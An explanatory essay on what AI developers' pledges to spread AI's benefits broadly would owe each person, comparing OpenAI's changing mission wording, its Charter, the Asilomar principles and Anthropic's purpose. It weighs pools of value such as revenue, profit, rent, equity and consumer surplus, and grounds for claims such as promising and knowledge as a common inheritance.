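# What "broadly distributed benefits" would owe each person: equal shares, priority to the worse off, and need in AI developers' pledges

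## What AI developers have pledged about sharing benefits

Since 2015, organisations that build advanced artificial intelligence have declared that its benefits should go to humanity at large. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said so in its founding announcement and has repeated it in its tax returns and in its Charter, a strategy document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar statement in its corporate purpose. The principles that AI researchers and executives drew up at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 include two similar statements.

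None of these texts gives an amount or a formula for calculating one. Distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with how to divide goods among people, offers several answers that would give the same person very different amounts. Whether the developers committed themselves to any of those answers depends first on their exact words.

### The word "evenly" in OpenAI's filings

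OpenAI (2015) announced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit that would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Its founders wrote in the same post that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The sentence ends that way on the company's website today, but on launch day it ended "as is possible safely", as the press release reprinted by Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both show. Both versions call for spreading AI itself evenly. Consistent with that aim, the founders promised to encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world.

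OpenAI's pledge to distribute *benefits* evenly appears in its tax returns. An American charity must describe its mission each year on a Form 990 filed with the Internal Revenue Service. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that this description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. OpenAI's first return, *Form 990* (2017), covers 2016, and an officer signed it on December 11, 2017. Its mission text includes the aim of ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Civic Intelligence reproduces the text on its website of nonprofit tax data. An early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, has nearly the same phrase about the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most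 of what people can do.

Willison extracted the mission text from all nine returns and compared the versions year by year. Gioino (2026) did the same in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

| Return for | Change in the mission text | Wording on distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | First version | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2018, 2019 | OpenAI drops a sentence about working "as part of a larger community" and sharing its plans openly | Same |
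| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | Same |
| 2021 | OpenAI will now build safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world do so | Same |
| 2022, 2023 | OpenAI adds that its AI "safely" benefits humanity | Same |
| 2024 | OpenAI cuts everything except one sentence | None |

OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, which an officer signed on November 13, 2024, still has the full phrase, including "widely" and "evenly". OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024, signed on November 17, 2025, drops both words and has only the mission "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". "All of humanity" conveys what "widely" did, arguably better, but the new sentence has no equivalent for "evenly".

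Hardly anyone noticed the loss of "evenly", and neither Gioino nor Willison mentions it. The press coverage was about safety, and some of it was careless. Gioino writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in her own list of the texts it first appears in 2022. She quotes OpenAI as saying that the words and the approach "changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. That goal is the same, but whether OpenAI's position on distribution is also the same depends on whether "evenly" was ever part of the goal or only decoration.

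The deletion alone is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about who should get how much. Whoever shortened the text also cut the statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", along with nearly everything else, and may not have weighed each word. Better evidence comes from the documents in which OpenAI had room to say more, where "evenly" was gone years earlier. The 2018 Charter does not contain the word, yet OpenAI kept declaring the old mission to the tax authority for six more tax years. In its 2018 return, according to the data in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI lists the release of the Charter among the year's achievements and still gives its mission as spreading benefits "widely and evenly".

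According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, a statement on the company's restructuring, the for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose written into its founding documents) and now has the same mission as the foundation that controls it.

### Broad is not the same as even

"Broadly" and "widely" are about how many people a benefit reaches. "Evenly" is about how alike the amounts are. Take a million dollars and a thousand people, and compare two ways of paying it out:

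- One person gets $999,001 and the other 999 get $1 each.
- All 1,000 people get $1,000 each.

Everyone gains in both cases, so the two divisions are equally broad by head count. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when all amounts are the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The first division scores 0.998 and the second 0. A benefit can also be very narrow but perfectly even among those who receive it, as it would be if ten people got $100,000 each and 990 got nothing.

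It seems wrong, as a matter of ordinary English, to call the first division "broadly distributed". Someone who promises broad benefits and then gives each person a dollar has betrayed the listener's trust, so "broad" probably implies some minimum below which a gain is too small to count. But it doesn't specify that minimum, or limit what the luckiest person may take once the others are above it.

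OpenAI's early phrase "broadly and evenly" is a further reason to distinguish the two words. If "broadly" already meant "in similar amounts", the founders had no need to add "evenly". This is weak evidence at best, since mission statements often pair words that mean nearly the same thing.

### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, still on its website in August 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Distribution is a more pressing question for such systems than for an ordinary product, because most adults live on what they earn. If machines outperform them at most paid work, they can't count on benefiting through wages.

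Four principles follow, and the first has the heading "Broadly distributed benefits". Beneath it are two short paragraphs, which come down to three undertakings. OpenAI will use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI to see that the technology serves "the benefit of all". It will avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". And, since its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", it will act to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise "broad benefit". (A fiduciary is someone who manages affairs on another's behalf and has to put that other party's interests first.)

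Given its heading, this contains surprisingly little about distribution. The commitment to the benefit of all covers how people use AGI, and a use can benefit everyone even if some people gain a million times more than others. The commitment about power limits how concentrated power can become, though "unduly" allows some concentration. Because wealth often brings power, this also limits the concentration of wealth to some extent, but possibly not by much. If fifty million shareholders each owned a tiny part of the AI industry, none of them would have undue power, even though most of humanity would own no part of it.

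The clause on conflicts of interest comes closest to covering money. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", which in practice meant investors, and it recognized that investors and employees might seek gains at humanity's expense. The clause protects humanity as a whole against these insiders, but it doesn't cover how humanity's share should be divided between, say, a nurse in Lagos and a lawyer in Boston. The fiduciary duty has the same limitation because OpenAI owes it to humanity as a whole. OpenAI could argue that it had fulfilled the duty by making the total benefit as large as possible, regardless of what any one person received.

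OpenAI's Charter does not mention shares, portions or equality. It uses the word "sharing" only for research on safety, policy and standards.

### The principles and the plan of 2026

OpenAI's chief executive added two longer statements in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, lists five principles. The third, "Universal prosperity", opens by wishing for a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life". Unlike anything in the Charter, this describes a standard that each person's life should be able to reach. Altman doesn't specify how much of the proceeds of AI anyone would need to reach it, and the word "can" makes it a matter of opportunity. The means he names are AI systems with plenty of computing power in everyone's hands, cheaper infrastructure, and "new economic models" that governments may need to consider. The last of these leaves much of the distribution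 to governments.

In the April text, "egalitarian" describes how decisions about AI should be made, not how money should be shared. Under the first principle, "Democratization", Altman wants key decisions about AI to come from "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles" rather than from AI laboratories alone. People with an equal say might vote for equal payments, payments to the poorest, or no payments. Altman also writes that "people have different needs", but there he is explaining why users should have wide freedom in how they use the products, and he doesn't discuss what anyone should receive.

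OpenAI's June 3 policy agenda (2026) repeats the five principles and adds little about sharing benefits apart from a passing mention of public wealth funds. These are publicly owned pools of investments whose returns go to citizens or to public spending. The idea comes from a paper the company published in April.

Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the text that covers the subject most fully. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) states that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". Unlike the earlier pledges, it uses the word "share", but it promises only an opportunity for one, which a person could have and still end up with nothing. The word "meaningful" also sets a minimum share without specifying how large it is.

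Elsewhere in the plan, Altman and Pachocki want AI to be available to everyone "to use as much as they need". They frame the plan with a comparison to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which suggests something closer to an ordinary utility than to the old socialist principle of distribution according to need, though the wording resembles it. A household on the grid can use as much electricity as it needs, but it pays for each unit. Needing a tool is also different from being in need. The users who need the most computing power are likely to be large companies and research laboratories, so supplying AI in proportion to that kind of need could send most of it to the people who already have the most.

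Altman and Pachocki speak of distributing the benefits of AI "as widely as possible", without the "and evenly" that appeared in the old tax returns. They also concede that many of electricity's benefits "reached people unevenly" before access spread and ordinary life changed, so they seem to think a good outcome can include unevenness, at least for a time. But they also write that a good future cannot be one in which a few institutions control "most of the upside", which is the strongest limit on inequality in any of OpenAI's texts from the Charter onwards. That limit would rule out an economy like the $999,001 division above, if the winner were a company, but it would allow a great deal of less extreme inequality.

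### Asilomar and Anthropic

The Asilomar principles are older than the Charter and came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, held in January 2017. The institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes breakout sessions in which groups discussed what basic principles everyone there could agree on. Two of the resulting 23 principles are about benefits, and a California resolution available on LegiScan quotes them in full. Principle 14, "Shared Benefit", is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", is that the economic prosperity from AI should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".

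Principle 14 calls for benefiting as many people as possible but doesn't specify what each person should get. Principle 15 is more specific than the Charter about what should be shared, namely economic prosperity, but it also uses the word "broadly". This may be because a group had to agree on the wording. A group can more easily agree on a sentence that both a libertarian and a social democrat can sign, and "evenly" would probably have lost some signatures.

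Anthropic's corporate purpose is vaguer than either. The company is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The beneficiary is again humanity as a whole. "Long-term" arguably includes people not yet born, which widens the group but doesn't specify how to divide benefits within it. The stated purpose doesn't mention money, which is covered elsewhere, for instance in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

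### Three blanks and three ways to fill them

To get from any of these sentences to a sum for a particular person, a reader has to fill in three things.

The texts differ on what is to be shared, referred to here as the pool. They name AI itself, its benefits, economic prosperity and computing power. The choice matters even if the rule is strictly equal shares. If everyone on Earth had a copy of the same system, a trading firm would make far more money with its copy than a subsistence farmer would, so equal access would produce very unequal benefits. Equal cash would not produce equal benefits either, because $1,000 changes more for someone who lives on $1,000 a year than for someone who lives on $100,000.

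The recipients are clear when a pledge names "all of humanity" or "everyone on Earth," but when Altman looks to "our governments" for new economic models, the natural recipients are the citizens of whichever country adopts one.

The pledges leave the widest gap on what rule should divide the benefits, and three readings are worth taking seriously. On the equal-share reading, each recipient has a claim to the same amount of the pool, whatever they already have. On the priority, or prioritarian, reading, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, so more of the pool goes to the worse off. On the needs reading, each recipient has a claim to what it takes to meet their needs, so people with greater or costlier needs get more. A claim here means something a particular person is owed, not just something it would be good to give them.

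OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2023 lean towards equal shares, though "as possible" makes this an aim rather than a rule. The Charter, the Asilomar principles and Anthropic's purpose don't lean towards any of the three readings. The April 2026 principles lean towards need, in so far as some people need more resources than others to reach an excellent life. In the June plan, "as much as they need" suggests need, with the doubts already mentioned, while the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" is an equal share of a product, if not of the money it earns. None of these texts gives extra weight to the worse off. Most are compatible with doing so, but the case for priority has to come from moral argument.

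## What counts as value generated by AI

Suppose an AI developer promises that a tenth of the value its systems generate will go to everyone. It charges 20 for a tool that is worth 100 to its users and costs 15 to provide. Its revenue is 20, its profit is 5, and its users are 80 better off. The developer would owe 2 if "value" means revenue, 0.5 if it means profit, and 8 if it means the users' gain.

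The largest of these sums is sixteen times the smallest, though each is a tenth of an amount one could reasonably call the tool's value. The largest also exceeds the company's entire profit, so to hand over 8, the company would have to charge its users more, and some would then stop buying. A promise to share AI's value therefore doesn't specify an amount until someone defines the pool being shared, and the choice of pool also determines who can pay.

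### Revenue and profit

Revenue is what customers pay a company. It is the easiest pool to define because the company receives it as money and can divide it exactly. But sharing revenue can be a heavy burden, because most of the money has to go to staff and suppliers. In the example, a tenth of revenue is 40% of the profit. If the tool cost 19 to provide, that tenth would be twice the profit.

Profit is the revenue left after costs. It belongs to the shareholders, and the company can give it away to the extent that they and the company's founding documents allow. Profit is as easy to divide as revenue, but accountants measure it in several ways, and the results differ greatly in Anthropic's recent accounts.

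Anthropic filed an S-1, the document in which an American company opens its books before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. It added results up to the end of September a week later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* has the figures for the nine months as a whole:

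| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | Amount | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Operating result (revenue less the costs of running the business) | Loss of $1.3 billion | Nothing |
| Adjusted operating result (leaves out pay in shares and some other costs) | Profit of $4.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Net result (after everything) | Loss of $104.0 billion | Nothing |

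The enormous net loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing. About $94 billion of it arose because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As investors valued the company more highly, those notes became more valuable, and the increase counted as a loss. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The adjusted figure has the opposite weakness because it leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to existing shareholders.

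The operating result is probably the fairest of the three measures of profit, but a company's donations can reduce it. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, after about $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without those charges it would have made roughly $1.4 billion. A pledge of "a tenth of profit" therefore has to specify whether profit is counted before or after giving, because if it is counted after, each gift reduces the amount available for the next.

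American securities rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts in an S-1, but not the accounts for part of a year. The audited figures should therefore be those for 2023 to 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.1 billion for 2025. The 2026 results are probably unaudited, though investors can sue if they are misleading.

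OpenAI's figures are less well supported. They come from documents it showed investors in November 2026. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, in the Wall Street Journal, reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss is an adjusted figure, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that it excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. The two companies' revenues are also not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

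If the pledges were about current operating profit, then, both companies could keep them in the third quarter of 2026 by paying nothing.

### Economic rent

Economic rent is income above what was needed to bring a resource or product into use. If investors would have funded the tool in the example for a profit of 3, then 2 of the 5 is rent. In theory, rent is an attractive pool to draw on because taking it would still leave investors enough profit to have funded the tool, so no useful products would be lost.

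In practice nobody reports this rent. Calculating it requires knowing what return investors would have settled for, which depends on the risk they took, so a company could always argue that its rent is zero. For example, if nine in ten AI start-ups fail, a tenfold return on the survivor may be only what it took to get people to invest in all ten.

Much of the rent may also go to AI developers' suppliers. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss partly to $5 billion of computing capacity that it hired at short notice for well above the price in its long-term contracts. Some of that premium pays for flexibility, but some is probably rent to the owners of scarce chips. An AI developer can't give away income that its suppliers earned, but a government could tax it.

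### Company equity

Equity is ownership of the company, and its price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can be worth a huge amount while the company is losing money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion counting those it may still have to issue as well (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). A tenth of the company was therefore worth about $110 billion or $150 billion. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* puts OpenAI's valuation in its current funding round at $1.25 trillion.

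Shareholders can give shares away, and a company can issue new ones, which reduces the percentage of the company that everyone else owns. Shares are easy to divide, but their value is unstable. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97, so a tenth of the existing shares gained nearly $20 billion in value in a day.

Giving people shares also differs from giving them an income. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends "in the foreseeable future", according to a line of the S-1 quoted in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so recipients would have to sell their shares to get money. If a developer gave away a tenth of its equity and later counted the tenth of its dividends paid on those shares as another gift, it would be counting the same gift twice, because the share price already includes expected future profits.

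### What users gain

Consumer surplus is the most users would have been willing to pay for a product, minus what they paid. In the example it is 80, by far the largest of the three pools. It belongs to the users rather than the company, in the form of time saved or questions answered. Each user's share depends on how much they benefit from the product, and nobody can redistribute the surplus without raising prices or taxing the users.

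The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how the gains from new technology are split between its makers and everyone else. His 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, summarised in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, estimates how much of the productivity gains of American businesses outside farming became extra profit and how much became lower prices from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. If an invention saves the economy $100 a year, its maker gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $4.50 in the third, while the $100 saving continues.

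Over the life of the invention, the maker's extra profit comes to 2.2% of the total surplus. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, concluded that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. That is slightly off, because society also pays the production costs.

Nordhaus's figure may not apply to AI, because it is an average over half a century and the whole economy, including many improvements that anyone could copy. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, and a developer that stayed well ahead of its rivals could keep far more than 2%. If its lead lasted only a few months, it might keep less.

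Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion of US revenue for four leading suppliers, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Sex Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation as $98 a month per user, multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months.

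In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues have since raised the figure to $172 billion a year. They surveyed American adults who use AI, 1,491 of them in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and asked whether the person would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange. They then fitted a curve to the answers, showing what fraction of users would keep the tools at each price. The area under the curve gives the average value per user, which was $124.50 a month in 2026. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion.

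This estimate may be too high, because no one actually had to give anything up and people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. It may also be too low, because 12% of users turned down even $500 and the researchers counted none of the value above that. The older estimate of $97 billion looks less reliable. According to the 2026 paper, the $98 figure comes from the July 2025 survey, and in a smaller survey in December 2024, half of users would have given up AI for about 50 cents. If so, the $97 billion estimate for 2024 applied a later and much higher valuation to that year's users.

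Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers get most of the gains, since the surplus is many times the $14.2 billion they cite as worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. That comparison is already out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, much of it from businesses. But the newer revenue figures don't refute the conclusion, because the survey also leaves out what those businesses gained.

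No single developer can take credit for the $172 billion, because the survey question was about giving up *all* AI tools. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much users of the different tools valued them. The value OpenAI adds beyond what its users could get from competitors is therefore likely to be much smaller than the value AI as a whole adds.

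### Added national output

The broadest pool is the rise in a country's yearly output that would not have happened without AI. No company has this to give, because it reaches people as wages, profits and taxes. Only governments can collect part of it and pass it on.

It is also the hardest pool to measure, because somebody has to estimate how the economy would have done without AI. National output counts goods at their market price, so it mostly misses what people gain from free products. It can even fall when a customer gains. If a tool that costs 20 replaces a translator who charged 60, the customer is better off, but spending on translation falls by 40. Output rises only once the translator has found other work, or the customer has spent the savings on something that would not otherwise have been made.

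The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* reports two large figures for this pool from the S-1. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers accounted for over $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, and it cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of a cumulative AI impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. The first figure is the value of work that people already do, some of which AI might take over. Distributing even a tenth of it as a benefit of AI would mean taking it from the people who now earn it.

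### Whether access is already the benefit

The remaining pool is access to the systems themselves. Developers can hand this over directly and divide it exactly, in messages per day or hours of computing power. Universal basic compute would give everyone the same allotment. Developers already give away a great deal of access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.1 billion of whom pay nothing.

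OpenAI could argue that this is what it promised, since its pledge is about benefits and people benefit from a free product without being paid. The argument is stronger if Nordhaus's result holds for AI and the makers keep only a few percent of the gains, because giving away all their profit would then add very little to what the public already has. In the example, giving away the profit of 5 would raise the users' gain from 80 to 85. A price cut that doubled the number of users could do far more good.

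Free digital products may also help poorer countries more, relative to their incomes. Suppose access is worth $50 a year to someone who lives on $1,000, and $1,000 to someone who lives on $50,000. The richer person gains twenty times as much in dollars, but the poorer person gains 5% of their income, compared with 2% for the richer person. In lecture slides on digital goods in general, Collis concludes that digitization reduces welfare inequality across countries.

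But this only helps people who have access. ChatGPT's weekly users are about one in seven of the world's people, and roughly a quarter of humanity is still offline, nearly all of it in low- and middle-income countries. People who are offline could still gain indirectly if AI made medicine or food cheaper, but those who spend more would save more. When prices fall by 10%, a household that spends $20,000 a year saves $2,000, and one that spends $500 saves $50.

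Among people with access, the gains are extremely uneven. The average American user in the 2026 survey valued AI at $124.50 a month, but the median was about $11.50, so half of users would give it up for that or less. That half therefore gets under 5% of the total surplus, or less than $8 billion of the $172 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks these estimates, infers that a small number of users get outsized value.

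At least within the United States, habit and type of job seem to affect how much people value AI more than money or education do. In the American survey, frequent users valued the tools at $37 a month more than infrequent users did, and people who used them for work valued them at $9 more. Income was only weakly related to the value people put on AI, and a college degree made no significant difference. These results support only part of the usual criticism of the access argument, which is that AI rewards people who already have skills, good devices and capital.

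Capital matters more among businesses, which the survey didn't cover. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, around 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over twelve months. Presumably they expected to make more from Anthropic's systems than they spent. The owners of these businesses get a kind of benefit that a person using a free chatbot does not.

Lost wages are a bigger problem for the argument. A worker who loses a job that paid $4,000 a month can't pay the rent with access to a chatbot, even if they wouldn't give up that access for $500. In some cases, the user's gain comes directly from the worker's lost wages. If a firm pays $20 for a tool that replaces $100 in wages, the firm is $80 better off and the worker is $100 worse off until they find other work. Anyone who counts the $80 as a benefit to humanity should subtract whatever wages the worker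 doesn't recover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't provide a full analysis of welfare.

A company can also change or withdraw free access. OpenAI added advertising to ChatGPT in February 2026, which Altman had earlier called an undesirable last resort. Users had no say because OpenAI had offered them free access without giving them a claim to it.

The argument that access itself distributes the benefits is fairly good for today's chatbots. Over a billion people find them useful every week, mostly for free, while the company that provides them loses money. But OpenAI made its promise about AGI, and the evidence on consumer surplus comes mostly from people who still earn a living or live with someone who does. If AGI took those earnings away, everyone might have access to an excellent AI worker, but that access might not replace their income, because their former employers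 would have it too.

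## Why anyone would be owed a share, and who is included

AI developers owe other people a share of what they earn only if something gives those people a claim to it. Without such a claim, a developer that shares nothing may be mean, as a lottery winner might be, but it isn't keeping anything that belongs to others. There are four main possible grounds for a claim: the developers promised to share, they built AI from knowledge that belongs to everyone, they owe compensation to people AI has harmed, and anyone with plenty owes help to people in need. Each can hold without the others, and each supports a different way of dividing the money.

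### A promise to eight billion people

Applied to OpenAI, the argument from promising has three premises:

1. OpenAI promised that artificial general intelligence would benefit all of humanity.
2. A promise gives whoever receives it a claim that the promiser keep it.
3. Every living person received this promise.

If all three are true, every living person has a claim on OpenAI.

OpenAI could dispute the first premise on the grounds that a mission is only an aim. A hospital whose mission is to end cancer hasn't promised any patient a cure. That is a fair reading of the tax returns, but in the Charter OpenAI also lists things it commits to doing and accepts a fiduciary duty to humanity, and people who speak of a duty usually mean more than a hope.

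The third premise is harder to defend. People who make a promise owe it only to those they promised, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. Usually the other person must also accept the promise, or at least have a chance to turn it down, and most of humanity has never heard of OpenAI's Charter.

Whether this matters depends on why promises bind. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two kinds of explanation. Some philosophers think promising is a useful social practice whose rules people ought to follow. Others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. A farmer in Niger who has never heard of OpenAI has no expectations of it, so on the second explanation the company can't wrong her by breaking its word. Liberman (2020) objects to theories based on expectations because people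 sometimes don't expect a promiser to follow through. That objection supports the claim of a cynic who read the Charter and never believed it, but it does little to support the farmer's.

A better reply is that people can make a promise for the benefit of someone who never hears of it. A man who promises a dying friend that he will look after her children owes it to the friend, but most people would say he also wrongs the children if he abandons them. OpenAI's early donors and employees are like the friend, and the farmer is like the children. The donors and employees accepted the promise, and presumably some of them gave money or turned down other jobs because of it.

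Even so, it is odd to think of the pledge as eight billion separate promises. The recipient of a promise can normally release the promiser from it. Nobody could collect releases from all of humanity, so OpenAI could never withdraw or change the pledge, however good its reasons.

The pledge might instead create what Kant called an imperfect duty. An imperfect duty requires people to take up a goal, such as helping others, but leaves them some freedom to choose whom to help, when and how much, whereas a perfect duty requires a specific act, such as repaying a lender. If the duty is imperfect, OpenAI could put all its money into curing one disease, and people with other diseases would have no grounds for complaint.

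The word "all" makes that reading difficult. Suppose a mill owner announces that her new mill will benefit everyone in the village. A family that gets nothing can fairly complain, but a family that gets $10 while another gets $1,000 has a much weaker complaint, because the owner never mentioned amounts. Likewise, OpenAI's promise probably gives each person some claim not to be left out, but no claim to a particular sum. How the benefits should be divided depends on the promise's wording, and only the word "evenly" in the old tax returns points to equal shares.

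### Knowledge as a common inheritance

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of the country's largest AI companies. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI's wealth must benefit humanity because developers built AI on humanity's collective knowledge, including its books, songs, computer code, research and conversations. He quotes Altman, who has himself described the models as trained on the "learnings of humanity". The argument needs these premises:

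1. Developers make AI from knowledge that people built up over many generations.
2. Nobody alive has a better title to that knowledge than anybody else.
3. Anyone who makes money from a common possession owes the other owners their share.

It follows that everyone has an equal claim to whatever part of AI's value comes from the knowledge.

The American revolutionary Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He reasoned that nobody made the earth, so everyone is born a joint owner of it, and a farmer owns only the improvements. Since nobody can separate a field from the work that went into it, Paine wanted landowners to keep their land but pay the community a ground rent. He would have collected the rent when property passed to heirs, taking a tenth of it, or somewhat more if the heirs were distant relatives. Everyone,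 including the rich, would get £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, because the money replaced an inheritance that belonged to every person by right.

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), George wanted the state to tax away nearly all the rent of land but leave owners their titles. Under the same approach, AI developers could keep their stock and the public would take only the economic rent. This is a smaller and less disruptive demand than Sanders's, but much harder to calculate.

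Later writers extended the argument from land to knowledge. Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist who helped found AI research, argued that everyone in a society should share part of its product as a "patrimony", because they jointly own many of the physical and intellectual resources behind it (text reposted by the blogger archerships in *Herbert Simon, dirty socialist*, 2003). He estimated from the gap between the richest and poorest nations that this social capital accounts for at least about 90% of income in rich countries.

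Alperovitz and Daly reach a similar figure in *Unjust Deserts* (2008), attributing up to 90% of current output to inherited scientific and technological knowledge. In an interview about the book, also titled *Unjust Deserts*, they told Lardner that part of their evidence was the economist Robert Solow's 1957 finding that increases in capital and labour explained less than 13% of American growth in the first half of the twentieth century. Solow attributed the rest to technical progress in the broadest sense.

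Solow's result doesn't show that anyone inherited 90% of today's output. His remainder includes everything he didn't count as capital or labour, such as better management. It also measures growth during those decades, much of which came from knowledge that people had only recently discovered or begun to use, so some of the credit belongs to inventors who were alive at the time.

#### Unequal contributions

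Paine's own reasoning provides an objection to extending his argument to AI. He thought people had equal claims to natural things but not to things people make, because equal shares in those would require everyone to have contributed equally, "which can never be the case". People made all the knowledge that goes into AI, and someone who wrote a widely used textbook contributed more of it than someone who never published anything.

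Daly says in the interview that nobody deserves the inheritance more than anyone else because no individual created it. This argument is strongest for old knowledge such as arithmetic, whose inventors are long dead. It is weaker for recent work such as last year's journalism, and living authors have a separate argument for compensation.

Paine's second argument covers things people make. He argued that nobody can get rich alone on an island, so anyone who accumulates wealth beyond what their own hands produce owes part of it back to society. This fits AI better than his argument about land, but he didn't claim that it makes everyone an equal owner, and he didn't say how much people owe.

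#### Using knowledge doesn't use it up

Sanders calls humanity's knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil", and the campaign group Equal Right makes the same comparison in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*. Unlike oil, though, knowledge isn't used up, so an encyclopedia is still available to everyone after a company trains a model on it. Paine wanted to compensate people because landowners had shut them out of the earth, but AI developers haven't shut anyone out of knowledge such as arithmetic.

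One reply is that owners can have a claim without suffering a loss. If two sisters own a painting and one sells prints of it, the other can ask for half the proceeds even though the painting is unharmed. But she has that claim because she co-owns the painting. The two sides disagree about whether humanity owns its knowledge in the same sense or whether knowledge is free for anyone to use.

A more promising reply is that developers combine free knowledge with scarce advantages such as chips, capital and a head start. Someone who can read every textbook still can't train a competing system. This is a good reason to share the rent from those advantages, but it rests more on limited competition than on inheritance.

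#### The developers' own contribution

Critics of Sanders also argue that he gives the developers too little credit. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* faults his bill for treating raw data as the source of value and discounting the discovery and technical judgment that make it useful. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* points out that the companies' workers and investors took a risk, since nobody could guarantee that their systems would succeed.

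Alperovitz and Daly reply that individuals are replaceable. If Bill Gates had never been born, someone else would have supplied similar software, but without the knowledge he and his rivals inherited, there would have been no computers. AI developers seem at least as replaceable, since several companies sell competing chatbots.

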